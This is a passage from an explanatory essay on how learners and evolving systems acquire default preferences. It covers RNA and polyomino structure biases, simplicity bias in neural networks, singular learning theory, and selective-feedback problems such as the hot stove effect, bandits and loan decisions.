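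Selection could explain this pattern if symmetry were useful, so Johnston and colleagues also simulated a case in which symmetry gave no advantage. In their model, the genome describes the edges of square tiles, which stick together to form shapes called polyominoes. All 13,079,255 shapes made of 16 tiles had the same fitness. Only 17 of them belong to the two most symmetric classes, so if all shapes were equally likely to become fixed, these 17 would make up about one in 770,000 of the shapes that did. They made up about 30 per cent. Randomly sampling 100 million genomes, without any evolution, predicted the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes well.

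All 16-tile shapes were equally fit in this model, but the map made symmetric ones more likely to evolve. More generations would not remove this preference, because selection does not favour one 16-tile shape over another.

The simulation shows that symmetry can become common without being useful, but symmetry may still have been useful in real proteins. The archive also contains only the structures that researchers have managed to determine, so it is not a random sample of nature. Johnston and colleagues think the bias towards outcomes that can arise in more ways is the main explanation, though they accept that the very close numerical match between proteins and polyominoes is probably partly due to chance.

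The evidence from RNA is more direct, because researchers can calculate how sequences map to structures. For natural molecules of 30 letters, the frequency of a structure in a database correlated at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. For broad classes of shape at 100 letters, the correlation was 0.92. For molecules of 126 letters, Martin and colleagues cite a finding that all 68 broad shapes in a database of natural RNA were among the 96 most frequent of about 10¹² possible shapes.

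Selection still matters in these cases, because a random sequence would be unlikely to do a particular biological job. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review by Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), suggests that the common structures may be reasonably fit anyway, because small differences in structure may have little effect on function.

### Another measure can give another default

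The counts so far use a *measure*, a rule that assigns a weight to each possible cause, under which every input is equally likely. A different measure can favour a different output. If each bit in the three-bit machine is a 1 with probability 0.7, the probability of A falls to 0.30 and that of D rises to 0.7³ = 0.343, which makes D the most likely output. If we instead treat the four codes that the machine reads (0, 10, 110 and 111) as equally likely, no letter is favoured.

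For continuous quantities, even "equally likely" can be ambiguous. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic example in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- Picking two random points on the circle as the chord's ends gives a probability of 1/3. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the opposite third of the circle.
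- Picking a random distance from the centre, between zero and the radius, gives 1/2, because the chord is long enough when it passes within half a radius of the centre.
- Picking a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4. The midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle that has half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different quantity. So a claim that most causes lead to some outcome is incomplete unless it specifies a measure over the causes.

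One reply is that moderate changes of measure don't reverse very large imbalances. If a new measure multiplies or divides each input's weight by at most c, the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs changes by at most a factor of c². The 4 to 1 advantage of A over D is easy to reverse, but the imbalances in RNA are much larger. Suppose one of the four letters has a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25, and the other three share the rest equally. For a 20-letter sequence, this can change the ratio between the probabilities of two structures by at most (0.30/0.233)²⁰, or about 150, so an imbalance of 10 orders of magnitude would still be almost eight. The effect compounds with length. At 100 letters, the same shift could reduce the imbalance by up to 11 orders of magnitude, but the imbalance would be 50 orders of magnitude or more.

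Dingle and colleagues tested a change of this kind in their model of the daily clock, which has 15 continuous parameters. They changed how they divided up the parameter values, and the results stayed qualitatively the same.

A more drastic change of measure, such as giving every RNA structure the same probability however many sequences it has, can remove the bias altogether. We can choose between these measures by comparing their predictions with nature. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* finds that sampling sequences predicts the frequencies of natural structures remarkably well. The argument is therefore stronger for evolution than for cases where no known process generates the causes, such as counts of the goals that an agent might have.

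Even in evolution, the relevant measure depends on where the population starts. In the 20-letter simulation, 2,580 of the other structures could not be reached from the starting structure by a single mutation, although some of them were quite frequent overall. In the three-bit machine, A has four times as many strings as C, but starting from 111 cancels this advantage because flipping one random bit gives A, B or C with equal probability. Martin and colleagues likewise note that mutations from the roughly nine million biomorph figures with only two genotypes each cannot be strongly biased.

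### When selection or mutation overrides the bias

A large supply of mutations can give selection rare variants it would otherwise lack. A population produces about NLμ mutants per generation, so a variant is likely to be present from the start if φ is greater than 1/(NLμ). The rare structure in the 12-letter race, with a φ of 0.0015, would need about 670 mutants per generation. A population of a million would produce that many if each letter mutated about 6 times in 100,000 copies. In Schaper and Louis's simulations, the rare structure appeared more often at higher mutation rates. A structure with a φ of one in ten billion would need about ten billion mutants per generation.

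High mutation rates can also favour frequent phenotypes for a different reason. Mutation tends to change a phenotype less often when many genotypes produce it, so its carriers have fewer harmful mutants among their offspring. Biologists call this the *survival of the flattest*. In the three-bit machine, flipping a random bit in one of A's strings gives A again two times in three, while any flip in C's string changes the output. Schaper and Louis saw this effect at high mutation rates when the rare structure's fitness advantage was relatively small.

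More time can have the same effect as more mutations if the environment stays stable for much longer than the rare variant takes to appear. If conditions change sooner, a different variant may become the fittest before the rare one appears.

Selection can also reach a rare form through a series of useful steps. Martin and colleagues looked for a beetle-shaped biomorph that only 4 of 46 million genotypes produce. The shortest path to it from a simple dot takes 13 mutations, and if each one increases fitness, selection can preserve it. Martin and colleagues consider it a weakness of this example that so many intermediate forms must each be fitter than the last. Mutations that leave the form unchanged make this requirement easier to meet, because they let a population reach new genotypes while passing through fewer different forms.

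The structure of the map can therefore make fit variants easier for populations to find, as well as harder. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations on three biologically realistic maps in which fitness was assigned at random. Features shared by such maps, including many genotypes per phenotype, made paths to the fittest target more accessible. But a population may not follow an accessible path. They also describe biomorph simulations in which 68 per cent of searches ended at a local peak, where every available change reduced fitness. The other 32 per cent were still moving within large networks of equally fit genotypes after a million steps.

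Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the argument may not apply at all to traits that depend on many genes. Populations often already contain plenty of variation in such traits, and mutations may change them about equally in every direction. Selection can then shift the trait by making existing gene variants more or less common, without the need for a rare mutation.

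## Do neural networks prefer simple answers because of their design, their training or the world?

Neural networks also have a many-to-one map, from *weights* to functions. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine which function the network computes. Many settings of the weights can give the same function, so functions that more settings produce may come up more often, as RNA structures with more sequences do.

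### A network with 27 settings

The smallest useful example is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and otherwise outputs 0. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3³ = 27 settings.

| Function | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven other functions, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 each |

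No setting produces the remaining three of the 16 possible functions. "Always 0" has so many settings mainly because b = −1 cancels any single positive weight. When b = −1, eight of the nine combinations of w₁ and w₂ give 0 for every input. The other four settings that produce "always 0" have b = 0 and no positive weight.

Suppose the only observation is that the input (0,0) gives 0. This rules out the nine settings in which b is 1 and leaves 18. Of these, 14 also give 0 at the unobserved input (1,1). A setting chosen at random from the 18 therefore has a 14/18, or 78 per cent, chance of giving 0 there. Repeating the observation a million times would not change this figure, because all 18 settings already give 0 at (0,0). A single observation that (1,1) gives 1 would eliminate the 14 and leave four.

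The preference in this example comes from the design. The domain doesn't determine the answer at (1,1), because the learner never sees that input. The 18 settings produce seven different functions, only three of which answer 0 at (1,1), so giving each function the same weight would lower the probability of a 0 to 43 per cent. If the unit output 1 for sums of 0 or above, 12 settings would produce "always 1" and four would produce "always 0", so the unit would still favour a constant function, but a different one.

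### Counting functions in larger networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, did the same kind of counting in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two layers of 40 units. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the network can express almost all of them. Without training the network, they drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

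The r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(89r). The most frequent one came up about 1 per cent of the time, whereas if all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 in 10³⁹. If the pattern holds for every function, the probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can confirm the pattern over only about ten of them. All the frequent functions were simple according to a compression measure, as the coding-theorem bound predicts. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

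These counts show that random networks are biased towards simple functions, but trained networks could still do well on new cases for another reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias. They used a network with ten layers of 40 units, whose *activation function* (the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output) was tanh. With tanh, drawing the starting weights from a wider range makes the network's behaviour chaotic and weakens its simplicity bias.

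Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Some networks began with a narrow spread of starting weights and others with a wide one. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the new cases. When the true function was simple, the networks with the narrow spread made far fewer errors than those with the wide spread. When it was very complex, both kinds did poorly. Both had the same layout, data and training algorithm, so the difference came from their starting weights, which are part of the learner.

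Even with the wide spread, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias was still too weak to offset the larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The networks with the narrow spread came close to this. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), raising K by 20 multiplies the number of functions by about a million but divides the probability of each by only about a thousand, so the more complex functions as a group are about a thousand times as likely.

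Mingard and colleagues also used the counts from random networks to predict what trained networks would do. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all cases fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, which is about one in 850 for an error rate of 10 per cent and 64 examples. They used Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with the frequencies in random networks. The results matched the main trends in trained networks, including how their complexity changed with the amount of data.

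### Does training add a preference of its own?

Engineers usually train networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on the training examples. *Stochastic* gradient descent calculates each adjustment from a small batch of examples instead of all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues linked their counts to trained networks by assuming that this process is almost equally likely to end at any setting of the weights that makes no training errors. If so, training only has to find a setting that fits the examples, and the network's design determines which functions are likely.

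In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among the settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new cases take up far more space than those that do badly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two tests that gave opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted all its training examples, using at most 32 examples from two classes. These networks did worse on new examples than networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier results to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and estimated the volumes with a method from molecular physics. In many of their models, the typical network that fitted the training data did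 about as well as a carefully trained one, or better.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. Guessing is too slow for larger sets, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy level. The algorithm moves through the network's settings by changing a few weights at a time, and estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the algorithm is more likely to move to combinations with low estimates. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts.

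Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and sorted images of handwritten digits or clothing into ten classes. The table gives the test accuracy of the smallest network, in per cent. "Typical fit" is the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training examples.

| Training examples | Digits: typical fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
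|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

With 30 examples, the typical fit scores about three times the 10 per cent expected by chance. No gradient descent took place, so this improvement must come from the design and the examples. Gradient descent then adds about 30 percentage points for digits and 27 for clothing. With 600 examples, it adds only about 14 points for digits and 9 for clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of training matters most when data are scarce, and that the design matters more as data accumulate.

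The digit results support this less clearly if we compare errors instead. With 30 examples, the typical fit made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues also point out that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones, and 600 examples is a small training set. Still, training clearly improved on the typical fit in these networks. The improvement did not depend on the randomness of small batches, since gradient descent on all examples at once did better than the stochastic version in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

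Engineers can also build a preference into training deliberately. *Weight decay* shrinks the weights a little at every step, so training favours solutions with small weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small weights and short programs for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has length K (its Kolmogorov complexity), the smallest total weight size that can produce the function grows in proportion to K/log₂ K. Training may not find these smallest weights, however. Musat's preliminary analysis also suggests that common random distributions of weights do not produce the same preference.

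### When more data strengthen the preference

In the 27-setting network, each setting either fits the observation or does not. Most networks have continuous weights, so many settings fit almost as well as the best one. More data can then strengthen a Bayesian learner's preference for the simpler solution.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* to describe such cases. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, summarise its account of how a Bayesian learner chooses between two solutions. A solution here is a setting with a lower loss than any nearby setting, together with its neighbourhood. The loss L is the average of −ln p over the data, where p is the probability that the network gave to each correct answer. After n data points, the posterior probability of a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its *free energy*:

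F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The solution with the lower free energy is more probable. The term nL measures how badly the solution fits, and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures its complexity.

The logarithm comes from the settings near the best one. If a setting's loss exceeds the lowest loss by d, its probability is e^(−nd) times that of the best setting. Settings with an excess loss well above 1/n therefore contribute almost nothing, and the volume of the region that still matters shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ ln n.

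For example, if changing one weight by w raises the loss by w², the remaining settings lie between −1/√n and 1/√n. This range shrinks as n^(−1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises only by w⁴, the range shrinks as n^(−1/4), so λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the output adds nothing to λ. A solution is therefore simple in this sense if many of its weights can change without raising the loss much.

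Suppose that two solutions have the same loss, and that λ is 2 for the simpler one and 5 for the other. If we ignore smaller terms, the log-odds in favour of the simpler solution are 3 ln n, so the odds are n³ to 1. At a thousand data points, the log-odds are about 21 and the odds are a billion to one. At a million, the log-odds are about 41 and the odds are 10¹⁸ to one.

The odds between the best setting of each solution stay the same because, as shown earlier, evidence doesn't change the odds between hypotheses that predict it equally well. But each solution also includes nearby settings that predict slightly less well, and more data eliminate a larger share of them around the complex solution, which shifts the overall odds toward the simple one.

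The outcome changes if the complex solution fits even slightly better. In the last column of this table, its loss is 0.001 lower.

| Data points | Log-odds for the simpler solution, equal loss | Log-odds if the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| 10,000 | 27.6 | 17.6 |
| 31,000 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 41.4 | −959 |

With this difference in loss, the preference for the simpler solution grows until about 3,000 data points and then declines. From about 31,000, the complex solution is more probable. The domain therefore determines whether the preference can last, because it determines whether the two solutions differ in loss. The domain also affects λ, which depends on both the network and the process that generates the data.

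Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a problem here for AI safety. Developers may want a system to follow a complicated set of values, while a simpler rule of thumb complies with them on most training inputs. Even if the intended behaviour has the lowest loss, training on limited data may still favour the rule of thumb.

The theory is about Bayesian learning, which gradient descent need not resemble. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2025) as evidence that it sometimes does. That study trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. As training continued, the networks first approached a simpler solution that worked for new problems, then settled on a more complex one that had memorised the training problems. More training steps thus had an effect similar to the one that more data has in the theory.

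Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar trade-off by counting bits. Their total is the number of bits needed to describe a model plus N times the extra bits it needs for each label, where N is the number of training examples. Suppose that a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 extra bits per label, while a complex rule takes 600 bits and needs no extra bits. The complex rule has the lower total once N exceeds (600 − 100)/0.05 = 10,000.

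Marty and colleagues tested such predictions on networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's colour was a simple but less reliable clue, and the networks switched from colour to shape as the training set grew. In another, each image carried a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermark predicted the label better than the digit did, but only for a network that had memorised the patterns. With more data, the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermark, which could mislead them in a new setting. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

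That is a close match, but Marty and colleagues estimated a model's description length from how quickly a network learned it. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when they appear together, but not that the features are simple for every learner.

The two theories differ when both rules predict equally well. In the bit count, the simpler rule keeps a fixed lead of 500 bits, while in singular learning theory its lead grows with ln n. More data of the same kind does not remove the lead in either case.

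### Tasks that do not suit a simple answer

A preference for simple functions helps when the function to be learned is simple. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where this preference does harm. They varied the activation function, which earlier work had found to be critical to the preference. Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Teney and colleagues used an automated search to find a better function for each task. The search repeatedly trained networks with a given activation function, then adjusted the function to improve their results on examples held out from training.

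For classifying images, the search found little to improve. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at something very close to GeLU, a smooth variant that is already in wide use. The gains were larger on other tasks:

- When networks had to give a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new functions clearly improved accuracy. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions.
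- On 16 sets of tabular data, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change such as a different day of the week can change the right answer abruptly.
- On 22 algorithmic tasks, including addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, ReLU networks averaged 19.9 per cent accuracy. A single new function that the computer had learned from all the tasks raised this to 61.5 per cent.

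Teney and colleagues also trained networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digits, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made them rely more on the photographs. Because the data allowed either solution in both cases, the preference came from the networks' design. Training mattered too, because with enough steps the networks came to rely mainly on the simpler features anyway.

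These experiments used small networks, and larger designs may weaken the bias in other ways. But the results suggest why ReLU suits image classification so well. Researchers developed their designs by trial and error, largely on image tasks, and kept what worked, so the match between network and task may be partly the result of human selection.

### Does simplicity explain success?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that a bias towards simple functions does not yet explain why networks do well on new cases. They contrast it with the classical theory of learning, in which simplicity is a property of the whole set of functions that a learner can choose from. If this set contains H functions and the chosen one fits m independent examples perfectly, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases is at most

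(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For 1,000 functions, 1,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, this is about 1 per cent. The guarantee holds even if all 1,000 functions are extremely complicated, because only their number matters. For 2¹²⁸ functions and 64 examples, the formula gives a limit of 143 per cent, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

Large networks have the same problem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Zhang and colleagues (2017) assigned random labels to the images in a standard training set, and the networks still learned them almost perfectly. A learner limited to a small set of functions could not have done this. Many researchers therefore explain the success of networks by a preference for simple functions among those that fit the data. They often call this preference *Occam's razor*, after the principle of favouring the simplest explanation.

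Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to its success on new cases. Which functions count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them. They argue that the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a general principle of method. In the 27-setting network, for example, the preference for 0 at (1,1) is correct if the true function is "always 0" and wrong if it is "both inputs are 1".

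A theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues use comes close to filling this gap. Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random weights fits all m training labels. If training picks each fitting function in proportion to its probability in random networks, the expected error rate ε on new cases satisfies, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

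Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two possible labels, P(U) is 10⁻²⁰, and δ is 0.05. The error rate is then at most about 5.5 per cent. If coin tosses had decided the labels, P(U) would average 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the limit would be about 51 per cent, no better than guessing. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee when the network's design suits the labels, and researchers can estimate P(U) without assuming that the world is simple.

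Sterkenburg and colleagues object that bounds of this kind are tight only when the learning problem suits the learner's prior. Such a bound can show that a network suits its data, but it does not explain why. Pakman and colleagues make a similar point about the volume hypothesis. Whether a region of weights generalises well depends on the test cases, so its volume alone cannot explain success.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible explanations for the match. The world as a whole may be simple, but they find such a general claim hard to believe and of little help in explaining particular successes. People may also collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. A more modest possibility is that each domain has its own structure, which may or may not suit a given network. For images, they cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who argue that real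 photographs share specific statistical regularities that deep networks are good at exploiting.

The results of Teney and colleagues fit this last possibility best, since the same bias suited image classification but did not suit many of the tables. Mingard and colleagues also credit the success of networks to both the bias and the structure of the data. Their experiments support this claim but do not explain why so many real data sets have the kind of structure that networks favour.

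## What happens when a learner sees only the results of its own choices?

Many learners influence which data they receive, unlike a network trained on a fixed set of images. Someone who picks a restaurant finds out how good it is, but not how good the others would have been that evening. With *selective feedback* of this kind, a learner can acquire a lasting preference even if it averages its results correctly.

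### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a safe option that always pays 0.4 and a risky one that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The risky option is the better choice because it pays 0.5 on average. The learner knows what the safe option pays, tries the risky one once, and from then on takes whichever has the higher average payoff so far.

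Half of the time, the first try pays 0. The learner then switches to the safe option and never collects the results that would correct its estimate. If the first try pays 1, it tries again, but later bad luck can still make it switch. For example, it switches after the results 1, 0, 0, which average 0.33. Overall, the learner permanently abandons the risky option, even though it is better, about 75 per cent of the time (assuming it stays with that option when the averages are equal). In the other 25 per cent, it keeps trying and its estimate approaches 0.5.

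The learner eventually corrects any overestimate, because overestimating an option leads it to try that option again. If the safe option paid 0.6 instead, a learner whose first try of the risky option paid 1 would keep choosing it until its average payout fell below 0.6, which would eventually happen.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They explore whether learning from one's own choices could explain why people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change, which observers usually attribute to character or culture. In the example, three quarters of learners settle on the safe option, although nothing in their rule penalises risk.

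The effect depends on the feedback the domain provides. If the learner saw the risky option's result in every round, even when it chose something else, its estimate would approach 0.5 and it would end up choosing the better option.

### Sampling less instead of stopping

A bad first impression may reduce contact without ending it. For example, a firm may hire fewer people from a university after its first recruits from there disappoint. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a bias remains even when contact is only reduced.

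In his example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs. If their average is positive, it draws ten more; otherwise, it draws one more. It then averages all the payoffs. The expected value of this final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners get a negative average.

The bias arises because the first two draws get more weight in the final average when they start out negative. Their average is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its mean distance from zero is 0.564. A positive start makes up 2 of 12 draws, so it contributes 0.564 × 1/6 = 0.094 to the final average. A negative start makes up 2 of 3 draws, so it contributes −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376. The later draws contribute nothing on average, so the expected result is (0.094 − 0.376)/2 = −0.141.

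Denrell proves that the same bias arises with any payoff distribution if a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. A learner that sampled more after bad results would have the opposite bias.

Because this learner never stops completely, the bias fades with more samples. If every learner in the example drew another 100 payoffs, the expected average would be only −0.0004. Until then, the bias can still matter. For instance, consumers avoid products with poor online ratings, so these products gain few new reviews that could correct an unfair rating.

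Most Bayesian learners end up with beliefs below the prior mean, even though they take into account that an average of three draws is less reliable than an average of 12. Denrell proves that their beliefs are still correct on average if the prior matches the distribution that the true values come from. When Denrell drew the true values from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, 53.4 per cent of learners ended with a negative belief. With noisier payoffs (a variance of 5 instead of 1), 57.7 per cent did. Learners with negative beliefs have less data, so their beliefs stay closer to zero. The smaller group with positive beliefs moves further from zero, which keeps the average belief at zero.

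Denrell describes most learners as underestimating, but their beliefs are low only relative to the average option. Each learner's belief is the centre of a symmetrical posterior, so the true value of that learner's own option is equally likely to be above or below the belief.

### Rational learners that stop for good

The learner that abandoned the risky option did not consider what another try might teach it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that even a learner that plans ahead, and accepts some lower payoffs in exchange for information, may never find the better option. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he considered a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and gives future profits less weight than present ones. A seller who follows the best possible policy may still never learn how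 customers respond to each price.

A small example shows why. A known option pays 0.5 in every round. An unknown option pays 1 or 0. It is either good, with a 70 per cent chance of paying 1, or bad, with a 30 per cent chance. The learner gives probability q to its being good, and a payoff one round later counts for only 0.9 as much. At best, a single try would reveal the truth immediately. Even then, the try would be worthwhile only if

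0.2 × 9 × q > 0.2 − 0.4q.

The left side is the expected future gain. If the option is good, the learner gains 0.2 in every later round, and those rounds together count as much as nine present ones (0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9). The right side is the expected loss in the present round. The inequality holds only if q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

If q starts at 50 per cent, it falls to 7 per cent once the unknown option has failed three more times than it has succeeded. An optimal learner gives up at that point, if not earlier. It never returns, because choosing the known option gives it no information about the unknown one. A good option has about an 8 per cent chance of ever reaching that point, so at least 8 per cent of optimal learners whose unknown option is good would abandon it.

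*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the general rule for choosing between a sure payoff and an unknown option. The learner calculates a number called the *Gittins index*, which depends on its current beliefs and on how much it values the future. It tries the unknown option while the index is above the sure payoff and stops once the index falls below it. After stopping, the learner gets no new data about the unknown option, so the index doesn't change.

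A learner can avoid this failure by giving more weight to future rewards. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that the Gittins rule leads to incomplete learning only when future rewards count for less than present ones, and cites a 1981 proof that learning is complete when they count equally. In the example, raising the weight of the next round from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the limit on q from 1/11 to 1/101.

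Harrison and colleagues analyse a less patient seller, who sets each price to maximise the expected profit from the next customer. The probability that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 if the first formula is right and 1.33 if the second is. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50 per cent, so neither a sale nor a refusal provides any evidence about which is right.

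A seller that gives the second formula a probability of two thirds will charge exactly 1, and that probability will stop changing. If the seller starts at one half, the probability can approach two thirds but never pass it. So if the second formula is right, the seller never discovers this. Even if the first is right, the probability still approaches two thirds half of the time.

With a different pair of formulas, the same kind of seller quickly learned which one was right. Its preferred price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12 as its belief changed, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95.

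### A prior that prevents exploration

A prior can keep a learner from ever trying an alternative. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) demonstrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed as a model of ideal intelligence. AIXI gives a probability above zero to every environment a computer could simulate, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less.

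Leike and Hutter construct a prior they call *dogmatic*. They choose an arbitrary rule of behaviour and add weight to one environment. This environment behaves exactly like the agent's ordinary mixture of possible environments as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent breaks the rule even once, the environment gives it a reward of 0 forever.

If the punishing environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, the agent assigns a probability of 10/11 to being permanently punished for departing from the rule. It can expect a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from departing, so it obeys whenever it expects more than that from obeying. While it obeys, every observation is equally probable under the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture, so the odds stay at ten to one.

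Yet the agent rules nothing out. If it departed from the rule once and received a reward, it would immediately know that it was not in the punishing environment. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, but generally not those of actions it doesn't take. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI choosing any option with an expected reward above zero, however poor.

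The fear of punishment here comes from the learner, since an agent with a different prior would explore the same domain. The domain only limits the agent to seeing the consequences of its own actions.

### Which problems trap a greedy learner

In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study which bandit problems can trap a greedy learner in a suboptimal choice. In a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's payoff. A *greedy* learner always takes the option that looks best on current data.

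What happens depends on how much the learner can infer about the other options from the payoff of the one it chooses. If it knows that two options' average payoffs add up to 1, and it keeps choosing one that pays 0.4, it will soon work out that the other pays 0.6 and switch. In this section's first example, the safe option's payoff of 0.4 implies nothing about the risky option, which might be worth 0.3 or 0.5.

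Slivkins and colleagues call the first of these possibilities a *decoy*. It matches the true payoff of the option the learner keeps choosing, but wrongly makes that option the best one. For problems with finitely many possible payoff patterns, they prove that the greedy learner can get stuck forever if and only if a decoy exists. Without a decoy, the learner's total losses grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

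They then look for decoys in common types of problem:

- When each option's payoff is a weighted sum of its features, almost all problems contain decoys.
- The same holds when the learner knows only that similar options have similar payoffs.
- A weighted-sum problem can become safe if the features vary enough from round to round, as they might with different customers. Whatever the greedy learner chooses, it eventually sees enough combinations to work out all the weights, including those that determine the value of the options it rejects.

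This result implies that much of the failure comes from the domain, but the theorem assumes that the learner already knows which payoff patterns are possible. The probability of getting stuck can also be very small, and it depends on the learner's initial data.

The seller with two demand formulas shows that the learner matters too. That problem has no decoy, yet the Bayesian seller gets stuck because it averages the two formulas and charges a price that is best under neither. A seller who acted on whichever formula fitted better would charge 0.78 or 1.33, where the formulas disagree, and would soon learn which was right. Slivkins and colleagues prove that any reasonable method succeeds when there is no decoy, but their definition of "reasonable" excludes a method that keeps choosing an option it has learned is inferior.

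### Loans and bail

Selective feedback also affects decisions about people. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan, and a judge learns whether a defendant will return to court only if the defendant goes free before trial. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the data contain outcomes (labels) only for the people selected by earlier decisions.

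A bank might approve 80 per cent of loan applicants and find that 5 per cent of those approved default. If it had approved everyone, between 4 and 24 per cent of all applicants would have defaulted, depending on what the rejected 20 per cent would have done. More loans under the same approval rule cannot narrow this range. A model trained on the bank's past loans will still produce predictions for the kind of people the bank rejects, but these predictions depend on the assumption that such people resemble approved applicants in some way.

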